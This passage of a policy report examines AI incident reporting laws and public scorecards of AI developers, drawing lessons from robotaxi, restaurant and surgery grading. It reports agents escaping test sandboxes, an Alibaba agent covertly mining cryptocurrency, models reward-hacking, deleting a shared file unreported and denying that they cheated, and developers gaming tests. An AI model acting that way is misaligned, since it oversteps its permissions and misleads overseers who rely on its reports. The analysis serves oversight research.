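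Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, criticises the order for leaving out near misses, such as sensor failures and remote takeovers by human operators. The public record also has gaps because Tesla's incident summaries are redacted. Bauranov's main complaint is that companies keep repeating each other's mistakes. Eight months after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, a Waymo robotaxi hit a metal barrier and kept moving, pushing it along five parked vehicles. These examples don't show how often mistakes recur, and some repeats are unsurprising because Waymo's fleet has grown. But they suggest that a public database alone does not make one company fix a fault that another has revealed.

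Under the proposed remedy, which comes from aviation, when one operator reveals a dangerous behaviour, the regulator would describe it and require every operator to test for it, fix it and prove the fix by a deadline. This would suit AI well. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, a regulator could have told every frontier developer to check whether its own test agents had reached the internet. Anthropic checked voluntarily and found three break-ins.

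A company can also report an incident but leave out the worst part, as Cruise did after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over. The robotaxi's software did not detect that she was underneath, and the car dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's crash report omitted the dragging.

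More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's driverless cars had dragged a pedestrian when Cruise met regulators the day after the crash, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Staff planned to let a video show the dragging and did not describe it aloud, but connection problems interfered with the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

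Cruise paid small fines: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted filing a false report. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its driverless service in California. The chief executive resigned that November, and a year later General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM blamed cost and competition, so the false report was probably not the only reason.

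The state AI laws have fines of about the same size, and regulators have no permit to suspend. An omission would also be harder to catch. The Cruise crash happened on a city street, left an injured victim and a video, and involved several agencies that could compare what the company had told them. An incident inside a developer's network may have none of these. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring developers to preserve the raw logs behind every report, so that a regulator could later check the report against them.

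### Whistleblowers and the public

Any of those 100 employees could have told a regulator about the dragging. California's SB 53 protects some AI workers who make similar reports. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it.

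SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on another team who came across faked logs would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report suspected violations of law. A company doesn't break the reporting rule by keeping quiet about an event it isn't required to report, so SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident limits what employees can safely reveal as well as what developers must report. Staff of outside contractors, like the one whose mistake exposed Anthropic's test environment, may have no protection under SB 53.

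Europe has a more direct channel. Since November 2025, people with a professional connection to a developer have been able to report anonymously to the EU AI Office. But whistleblowers can reveal only what someone inside the company has noticed, and apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about the three break-ins until the company searched for them.

Users and victims see a different set of problems, and Wei and Heim list both as possible sources for an incident reporting system. Reports from the public are often vague, but a good form could make them much more useful. Users who send feedback to OpenAI can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the exact logs, and a government form could include a field for this ID. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to set up channels for reports from affected third parties. A company that found a suspected intruder in its network could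 then alert the developer.

### Sorting the reports

More sources of reports mean more reports to triage, which involves deciding which need attention first, which can wait, and which need none. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, names the triage of incident information as one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

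When serious incidents are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly false alarms and still miss some serious reports. Suppose a state office received 10,000 public reports a year, 20 of them about something serious. A filter that caught 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would pass on 18 real cases and about 200 false alarms. Staff could easily read those 218 reports, but they would never see the other two serious ones. A stricter filter would save staff time but miss more serious reports. The Philadelphia police system made the right decision for detectives when it marked the false tip as spam, but as a result nobody there learned that an AI model had sent it.

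An office can improve on a simple filter by grouping reports. It should look into twenty complaints about the same model in one week, even if each is trivial, and send a report from an organisation that has lost data straight to a person. It also needs to check a random sample of the reports it has set aside to find out what the filter misses. However, the law does not require the offices in California and New York to read any public reports.

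Specialist staff will be hard to find and keep. According to Bauranov, NHTSA lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, while the robotaxi industry was expanding. Few people know this field, and they change jobs quickly. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports. Another has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

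## How AI developers are publicly scored now

A public score of an AI developer can measure four different things:

- the harm its systems have caused
- how well it reports incidents
- the safety practices it describes
- how its models behave in tests

A developer can do well on one kind of score and badly on another. The false tip to the Philadelphia police, which no detective ever saw, would hardly affect a harm score. A reporting score would reflect the nine days Anthropic waited before telling the police. A score based on the practices developers describe would depend on whether Anthropic had published rules for what its agents may do on other people's websites. A test score would depend on how often the model that sent the tip submitted forms without permission on a mock website.

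### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card that the nonprofit publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. Most domains deal with what companies describe, but the index also includes some evidence on harm, reporting and tests.

| Domain | Indicators | Main evidence | Highest grade | Lowest grade |
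|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Companies' accounts of their own and outside testing | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety test results, safeguards, major incidents, military use | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing serious risks | B- | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategies and research on controlling future AI | D+ | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policy and record | B | F |
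| Information sharing | 10 | Openness, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, lobbying | B+ | D- |

The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The experts then graded the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them across the experts in each domain, then across the six domains.

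Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) both got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed, with Mistral last at 0.33.

The large gaps in score probably reflect real differences in what the companies publish, but the small ones may not. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, so a slightly different grade from one expert in one domain could have reversed their order. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

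Incidents count for little in the final grade. Incident reporting is one of ten indicators under information sharing, and major incidents are one of nine under current harms. If the experts gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, the two would make up about 3.5% of the overall score. With that weighting, a company that went from an F to an A on incident reporting would gain only 0.07 points, compared with the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

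Two other information-sharing indicators are harder to defend. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. The other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. If the indicators are weighted equally, endorsing that statement would raise a company's grade as much as perfect incident reporting.

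The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, the Philadelphia tip and Anthropic's discovery of its three break-ins, so the July grades don't reflect any of them. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in that edition for other reasons. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect missing answers rather than worse practices.

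### The index's evidence on incidents

The institute publishes the grading sheets that it gave the experts. Its sheet on incident reporting contains this evidence:

| Company | Commitment to notify authorities | Published reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Detailed procedure for meeting California and EU deadlines | Regular reports on misuse of its models |
| OpenAI | No written requirement | Nine entries on misuse, 2024 to 2026 |
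| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to the public | One report on misuse, January 2025 |
| Meta | Summaries of risks from internal use, "as appropriate" | Would update a risk report after a major incident |
| xAI | Nothing found | General aim of transparency |
| Mistral | Nothing found | Nothing found |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | A description of Chinese law | None |

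So companies differ mainly in their written policies and their reports on misuse, and neither is good evidence of how a company reports its own failures. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although California's law already applied to it and it later notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. The misuse reports mostly describe what hackers, fraudsters and propagandists did with a model, so a company could publish them regularly without disclosing its own failures, such as an agent escaping from a test.

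The sheet describes the American companies' conduct and policies, but for the three Chinese companies it only summarises rules on removing and reporting illegal content. An expert couldn't tell from the sheet whether DeepSeek had ever reported anything.

The sheet on major incidents is more informative because it covers what went wrong and how each company responded. Researchers found a DeepSeek database with more than a million exposed records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek secured it within about half an hour but never replied to the researchers. Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. xAI first blamed its users and later announced restrictions, but journalists found that people could still get around them.

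But the incidents are so different that it's hard to compare companies. State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Staff at OpenAI reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent violence and recommended telling the police. The company only banned the account, and the user killed eight people months later. Mistral's entry is the theft of its own source code. Meta's includes a $375 million penalty for misleading consumers and endangering children on its platforms, in a case that was not only about AI.

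Alibaba's entry shows how such a list can make a developer that discloses an incident look worse than if it had kept quiet. During training, one of the company's agents probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside server and used the company's computing power to mine cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall caught the activity, and its researchers described it in a paper.

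The sheet also seems to contain a mistake. Its entry for Alibaba includes survey answers about emergency drills and the ability to withdraw a faulty model within 12 hours, but Alibaba didn't answer the survey. The answers probably came from Z.ai, which did, and whose incident-response arrangements the institute praises elsewhere. If the experts saw the same version, they may have credited Alibaba with Z.ai's preparations. The two companies' scores differed by only a hundredth of a point.

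### Scores for promises and policies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) relied less on the judgment of individual experts. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

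The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 yes-or-no answers, or 76%. That isn't especially high, since two people flipping coins would agree about half the time. The whole group discussed the other 117 answers until it agreed, then published every final answer with a reason and a source so that companies could dispute specific answers.

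This openness also makes mistakes easier to find. The paper gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits the paper's breakdown, in which eleven companies scored zero and three met two of the three requirements.

Some points were easy to get. The average score for watermarking was 92%, mainly because companies that don't make images or audio got full marks. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum to share information because they belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it through agreements that let a federal institute test their models, so a company could get this point without ever reporting an incident.

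The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Members may well have better practices, but membership itself also earned points because the researchers counted the forum as a place where companies share information about risks. The Future of Life Institute's sheet on incident reporting also describes the forum's sharing agreement, in identical words, under Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Both scorecards therefore give weight to an arrangement whose results outsiders can't check. In February 2026 the forum said that its members had shared information under the agreement, but it didn't say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident they had shared.

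Governments now get similar grades. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. About a quarter of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while about two-thirds had them for setting standards. The report warns against treating the results as a ranking.

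The criteria reward arrangements that outsiders can verify, such as a law or a responsible agency. A country could probably score well by passing a reporting law and opening an office, even if developers sent it nothing useful. The company scores have the same weakness, because they count a written reporting policy whether or not anyone follows it.

### Counting reported harm

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* comes closest to scoring developers on harm. It classifies 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity, and one view groups them by alleged developer. The developers are "alleged" because a news story can name a company before anyone has established that its system was responsible. Other incidents have no known developer, since the victim of a deepfake fraud, for example, can rarely tell whose software made the fake. A developer whose name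 appears on its product will therefore be linked to more incidents than one whose freely downloadable model is hidden inside someone else's product.

The tracker also inherits the database's biases, and its developers say people should treat the patterns as indicative and check them with further analysis.

A language model rates the severity of each incident on ten types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well this works. Two experts rated the same ten incidents separately and then settled their disagreements. The researchers compared eight language models' ratings with the experts' agreed ratings.

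The experts' separate ratings agreed only weakly. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Several language models matched the settled ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This supports using a language model instead of a single expert, but it doesn't make the ratings reliable, because 0.31 is a low standard. A ranking of developers by incident severity could therefore change depending on which person or model rated the incidents.

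The pilot also measured how often each model gave the same rating when it classified the same incident three times. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 69%. Ten incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers plan a larger study.

At the time of the pilot, the tracker used Claude Sonnet 4, so a model made by Anthropic was rating the severity of incidents at Anthropic and its competitors. The pilot didn't test for favouritism, and there is no particular reason to suspect it. But the researchers could easily guard against it by having models from two or more developers rate every incident. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could be one of them, since it did about as well as the best Claude model in most of the pilot.

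### Testing models for cheating

The AI security start-up Gray Swan scores models on their behaviour in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which opened on 1 December 2026. Its 17 benchmarks cover dangers such as hidden instructions in web pages and help with biological weapons. The benchmark most relevant to control incidents measures reward hacking, or cheating to satisfy the letter of a task.

Gray Swan puts each agent through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. In a real company, this would be a small control incident.

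Cheating rates varied widely across the 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% each, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

These scores are for individual models, and it isn't straightforward to turn them into scores for developers. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google would do fairly well if it were scored on Neon, and worst of all if it were scored on Gemini 3.8 Flash. An average would depend on how many old and cheap models Gray Swan had included.

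The ranking can also change with the test. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it had tested on hacking tasks sometimes cheated. The Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). OpenAI's other two models also tried more often than Anthropic's two, which did so in 9.1% and 7.8% of runs.

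Anthropic's models had lower cheating rates than OpenAI's in July, but the order was reversed in December. The two tests used different models, tasks and definitions of cheating, and OpenAI may have improved its training after the Hugging Face breach. Still, a company choosing its supplier by cheating rate would have picked Anthropic in July and OpenAI less than five months later.

Testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because most of the models in the British tests would not admit it, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Tests can also cause near misses. In one British run, a set-up mistake made the task impossible, and the model kept trying until it ran code that reached internet services outside the institute. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

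### How the scores compare

| Score | Mainly measures | Who produces it | Can outsiders repeat it? | Easiest way to look better without being safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Described practices | A nonprofit that campaigns on AI | Partly; the evidence is public but individual grades are secret | Write better policies |
| Wang and colleagues | Described practices | University researchers | Yes; every answer has a published source | Publish a document for each question |
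| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Reported harm | A university project, using a developer's model for ratings | Partly; severity ratings vary | Keep incidents out of the news |
| Gray Swan | Behaviour in tests | An AI security company | No; the test items are private | Train models to behave well when they recognise a test |

Both the Future of Life Institute and Wang and colleagues rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on the companies' own documents. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

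Even if a company publishes its incident-response plan only to earn a point on a score for published documents, outsiders can read the plan and later ask whether the company followed it. But a company that improves its place in an incident count by keeping failures out of the news leaves the public less informed.

Gray Swan keeps its test tasks private so that developers can't train their models on them. This makes its score harder to game, but it also means outsiders can't reproduce the score exactly. A determined developer might still find the tasks in its logs, because Gray Swan normally has to send them to the developer's servers to test a closed model. Gray Swan could reduce this risk by regularly replacing some of the tasks and publishing the old ones, which would also let outsiders check whether those tasks were fair.

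None of the scorers is fully independent of the companies. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but its list of changes includes a credit to Meta on the cheating test and results for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently Gray Swan's own version. Zeng, who co-led the study of governments, is also one of the seven experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute. Those companies include Alibaba Cloud, whose employees are among the government study's members and contributors. These links don't show that anyone changed a grade, but they are a good reason to publish individual grades and declare interests.

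All of these scores are weakest at measuring how well developers report incidents. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for this, but its experts had to judge policies and misuse reports instead because the incident reports are confidential. They couldn't see how long a developer took to notice an incident, whether it met the reporting deadline, or what it left out of its report.

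## What public scores did in other sectors

Public scores for AI developers are too new to show whether they make developers behave more safely. Restaurants and hospitals have had public scores for much longer, and researchers have studied their effects. The evidence for the best-known success, restaurant grading in Los Angeles, looks weaker since a re-analysis. Publishing death rates for heart surgery seems to have left some of the sickest patients worse off.

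### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later Los Angeles County voted to grade restaurants, and it began issuing grades in January 1998. Its inspectors already scored restaurants out of 100, deducting, for example, 5 points for food at the wrong temperature and 3 for signs of cockroaches. Under the new system, each restaurant also got a card after its next inspection, with an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card immediately, while others at first let the owner decide.

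Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records with tax data on restaurants' revenue and with hospital admissions. They found three effects where display was compulsory:

- Inspection scores rose by 5.3%.
- Revenue started to depend on hygiene. Before the cards, a restaurant that improved its score earned no more than before. With the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade ones, and fell by 1% at C-grade ones.
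- Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%.

The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A raised its annual revenue by nearly $15,000 compared with having no card, which would pay for a lot of cleaning.

Where restaurants could choose whether to display their inspection grade cards, revenue did not differ significantly between the grades. Jin and Leslie suggest that customers didn't know display was optional for some restaurants, so they assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for its inspection. AI developers that decline to answer a survey or publish a policy may benefit from a similar misunderstanding.

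Some of the rise in scores came from more lenient inspectors. After grading began, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. The most likely explanation is that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The hospital figures were therefore the most important evidence, because lenient scoring doesn't prevent food poisoning.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the Los Angeles study appeared. Officials or commentators cited that study's illness finding in 61% of the policy debates the researchers identified. But the finding did not hold up when the researchers added more years of hospital data and records of confirmed infections.

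A salmonella outbreak confounded the original result. In the mid-1990s, southern California had one of the largest outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contaminated eggs from a single large ranch, and infections were already falling when grading began. Between 1997 and 1999, the rate of reported salmonella cases fell by 41% in Los Angeles County and by 46% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of southern California, where no county had introduced grades in those years, they found about the same apparent benefit as in Los Angeles.

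In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell clearly compared with central and northern California, but not significantly compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that grading in Los Angeles may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too, for example if a restaurant chain cleaned up all its branches at once. But to explain the result, the effect would have to be about as strong in Orange County as in Los Angeles, which is hard to believe. Ho and colleagues also looked for such spillovers and found no significant ones.

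The health benefit is therefore unproven. The re-analysis did not examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the grades and that restaurants wanted better ones.

### Grades in San Diego and New York

In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten other jurisdictions, focusing on San Diego and New York. The two cities' grades failed for opposite reasons.

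San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. Of its 8,941 graded restaurants in late 2011, 99.9% had an A, eight had a B and none had a C, so diners could learn almost nothing from the grade. Inspectors had given 703 establishments exactly 90, the lowest score for an A, and only two an 89. Decades earlier, one inspector had told a newspaper that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but "I usually warn somebody at that point". Owners could also pay for another inspection within 30 days.

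The numerical scores behind San Diego's restaurant grades were more useful than the letters. A restaurant's score explained about a quarter of the variation in scores at the next inspection, so the inspectors were measuring lasting differences between restaurants, which the letter grades hid.

New York began grading restaurants in July 2010. Inspectors add up penalty points, and a restaurant with 13 or fewer gets an A. The city gave plenty of Bs and Cs, but scores explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next comparable inspection. Per Se, which has three Michelin stars, got 23 points, then 8, then 41. A restaurant that scored in the A range had a 37% chance of scoring in that range at the start of the next round of inspections, compared with 20% for one that had scored in the C range. So the grade helped slightly in predicting later results, but much less than a large letter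 in the window suggests.

Ho thinks New York's complicated checklist may be responsible. Inspectors there could choose from 68 scored violations, compared with 48 in San Diego, and had more freedom over the points for each. A restaurant got 6 points for 30 fresh mouse droppings in one place and 7 points for 31. A city audit found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others 50, although the city was supposed to assign inspectors at random. AI incidents would be harder to score consistently than mouse droppings, which can be counted. Experts in the MIT pilot study agreed only weakly on how severe an incident was.

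New York's restaurants also found ways around the system. A restaurant with a poor result could post a "grade pending" sign until a hearing. Several pizzerias and a bagel shop reportedly registered as supermarkets or wholesalers, which put them under a state department that did not grade them. As in Los Angeles, inspectors seem to have helped restaurants close to the cutoff, which for an A in New York was 13 points. Before grading began, slightly fewer inspections ended with 13 points than with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14.

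In the first year and a half, food poisoning complaints to the city's phone line did not fall, and neither did internet searches for "food poisoning" compared with nearby areas. These measures are crude and could miss a small improvement in health, but they should probably have shown an effect as large as the one claimed for Los Angeles.

Grading's supporters had not expected it to draw inspectors away from the restaurants with the worst scores. Before grading, 8% to 15% of inspections were follow-up visits, generally to those restaurants. That share fell below 5% as inspectors spent more time on re-inspections to settle grades, and 58% of the re-inspections went to restaurants in the B range. An AI agency that published grades could have the same problem if every developer with a B appealed, especially since it would have far fewer staff than New York's health department.

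### Death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons that November.

A raw death rate would be unfair to surgeons who take the hardest cases, so both states used risk adjustment. Statisticians use recorded characteristics, such as age and other illnesses, to estimate each patient's chance of dying. They then add up these chances to get the expected number of deaths among a surgeon's patients. A surgeon who loses four patients when five deaths were expected looks better than one who loses two when one was expected.

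Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, explain why surgeons might still turn away very ill patients:

- **Surgeons know more than the model.** Suppose that two patients have diabetes and the model gives each a 4% risk of death. The surgeon examines them and realises that one has a far more serious case, with a true risk of 12%. Operating on that patient adds 0.12 expected deaths to the surgeon's record, but the adjustment allows for only 0.04. Refusing the patient improves the score without any improvement in the surgery.
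- **Easy cases hide poor surgeons.** Good and bad surgeons get similar results with fairly healthy patients. A bad surgeon who operates only on them is therefore hard to identify.
- **Bad luck costs more than good luck brings.** Even if the adjustment is right on average, results vary more among very ill patients. A few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a published list and ruin a reputation, while a lucky year brings no comparable reward. Small numbers make this worse. For a surgeon with two expected deaths a year, one extra death raises the rate by half.

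In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on decisions.

Several earlier studies found dramatic improvements in New York, but they looked only at patients who had the operation, which can be very misleading. Suppose 100 people need bypass surgery. Ninety have a 2% risk of dying in surgery. The other ten are severely ill, with a 20% risk of dying if they have surgery and a 40% risk if they don't. If surgeons operate on everyone, about 3.8 people die and the published death rate is 3.8%. If surgeons refuse the ten sickest, the published rate falls to 2%, but about 5.8 people die.

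To avoid this error, Dranove and colleagues followed all elderly heart attack patients in Medicare, the federal insurance programme, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states between 1987 and 1994.

The one clear benefit of the report cards was better matching of patients to hospitals. Surgeons performed more bypass operations on healthier patients and fewer on sicker ones, and the total rose. According to a summary by the University of Bristol, hospitals instead gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the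 short run.

That qualification matters because the data end in 1994, and hospitals may have needed longer to improve their surgery than to change which patients they accepted. Only two states had such report cards, so the result is also reliable only if nothing else changed heart care there at the same time. Still, this is better evidence than a falling death rate among patients the surgeons had chosen.

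Keeping the scores private would not be an easy solution. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012), a blog post reviewing the research, concludes that report cards improve quality and affect patient selection only when they are public.

### When publicity improves conduct

The restaurant and hospital cases suggest that a public score is more likely to improve conduct when an outside body measures the result, the audience can act on it, and the scored party can't easily change what is counted. The cases also show that no single condition is enough.

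**Outside measurement.** Los Angeles used county inspectors who arrived at random times, so restaurants couldn't clean up just for the visit. San Diego also used outside inspectors, but almost every restaurant got an A. Being independent didn't stop inspectors from feeling sorry for an owner with 89 points or wanting to avoid an argument. New York's independent inspectors scored inconsistently. These studies don't compare outside inspection with self-reporting, so they can't show how much it helps, but if inspectors who gain nothing from an A will round up an 89, a restaurant grading itself surely would too.

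**Public scores help more when their audience can act on them.** A diner who sees a C in the window can walk to the next restaurant. Showing the score while people are choosing also helps. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to get a second.

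Elsewhere, the audience for public scores responded less. Ho and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which report cards only slightly increased patients' tendency to choose better-rated homes. In another study they cite, school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect shrank because the grades varied so much by chance.

Heart surgery is the strongest evidence that public scores can fail even when people use them. The improved matching suggests that patients or their doctors used the report cards, yet outcomes got worse. In New York, about six in ten people had seen the restaurant grades and considered them at least some of the time, with no visible benefit to health. When people act on a flawed score, the scored party has a stronger reason to improve it by whatever means is easiest.

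Surgery scores did more damage than restaurant grades, and the main reason seems to be that surgeons can improve their scores by choosing their patients. A restaurant can't improve its grade by choosing its diners, so it has to clean the kitchen or persuade the inspector.

However, a score can still work despite some gaming. In Los Angeles, inspectors nudged some restaurants up to the 90 points needed for an A, and customers still favored restaurants with an A. Whether the gaming hurts somebody matters more. Diners lose little if an 89 becomes a 90, but a patient may die if a surgeon protects a score by refusing to operate.

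Leslie, one of the economists behind the Los Angeles study, warned against applying its lessons everywhere. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie gave the example of health maintenance organisations, which combine insurance with medical care. One customer may want the cheapest and another the best, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to both. The organisations might also adapt to the grading criteria, even if the criteria were wrong for them.

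### How far AI developers meet the conditions

Outside companies such as Gray Swan already measure how AI systems behave in tests. Incidents mostly lack outside measurement because developers write their own reports, much as if each restaurant inspected its own kitchen and sent the county a summary.

AI customers could act on a score fairly easily, since many can switch models, but it's less clear that they would want to. Diners who avoid a dirty restaurant protect their own health, whereas much of the harm from AI incidents falls on people other than the customer. Diners can also often find an equally good meal at an A-grade restaurant nearby, but a company that needs the best coding model may have to accept a less capable one to get a better safety grade. Few customers seem to leave a company even after a breach of their own data, so probably few would leave over a breach of someone else's.

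Customers may care more about failures that also make the product worse. An agent that deletes another team's files, for example, is a nuisance to the customer as well as a safety problem. A score for such behaviour could affect sales, but a score for how promptly a developer reports to a state office probably wouldn't.

Other audiences may matter more than ordinary customers:

- **Insurers** have a direct interest if they have to pay for damage that agents cause. They could charge more to cover a company that uses a badly scored model.
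- **Large buyers** could follow a precedent in health care, where Dranove and colleagues note that many private insurers and groups of large employers used published death rates when deciding which doctors and hospitals to include in their networks.
- **Employees** with rare skills can choose between developers, so a bad grade could make recruitment harder.
- **Regulators** could inspect the lowest scorers first, which is the opposite of what happened in New York. But a regulator that can already read the confidential reports has less need of a public grade.

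These are reasonable guesses about incentives, but the restaurant and hospital studies did not test them for AI. Powerful audiences also have a drawback, because a developer that could lose a government contract over one bad grade would have the same reason as a frightened surgeon to avoid anything that might hurt its record.

The condition AI developers meet least well is that the count must be hard to manipulate. A developer could lower its count by refusing to sell to hospitals, where mistakes are most likely to injure someone, even if its model was safer there than the one the hospitals would buy instead. It could call an agent's escape part of a planned test, much as a pizzeria calls itself a supermarket. Calling a minor incident a near miss would do about as much harm as rounding a score of 89 up to 90. Keeping fewer logs would be closer to turning away the sickest patients, because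 the developer's score would improve while serious failures became harder to find and fix.

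## Designing a public score from incident reports

A developer can lower its count of reported incidents by keeping fewer logs, so a ranking based on that count would be worse than no ranking. A useful score has to separate how often a developer's systems fail from how hard the developer looks for failures and how many of them it reports.

### What a count of reports measures

The number of reports that an agency should expect from a developer is the product of four quantities:

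expected reports = exposure × true incident rate × detection rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents could happen. The detection rate is the share of incidents that the developer notices, and the reporting rate is the share of noticed incidents that it reports. Only the true incident rate measures safety. The table gives an invented example. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour.

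| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 100 million agent-hours | 50 million agent-hours |
| True incidents per million hours | 0.5 | 1 |
| Actual incidents | 50 | 50 |
| Incidents noticed | 40 (80%) | 15 (30%) |
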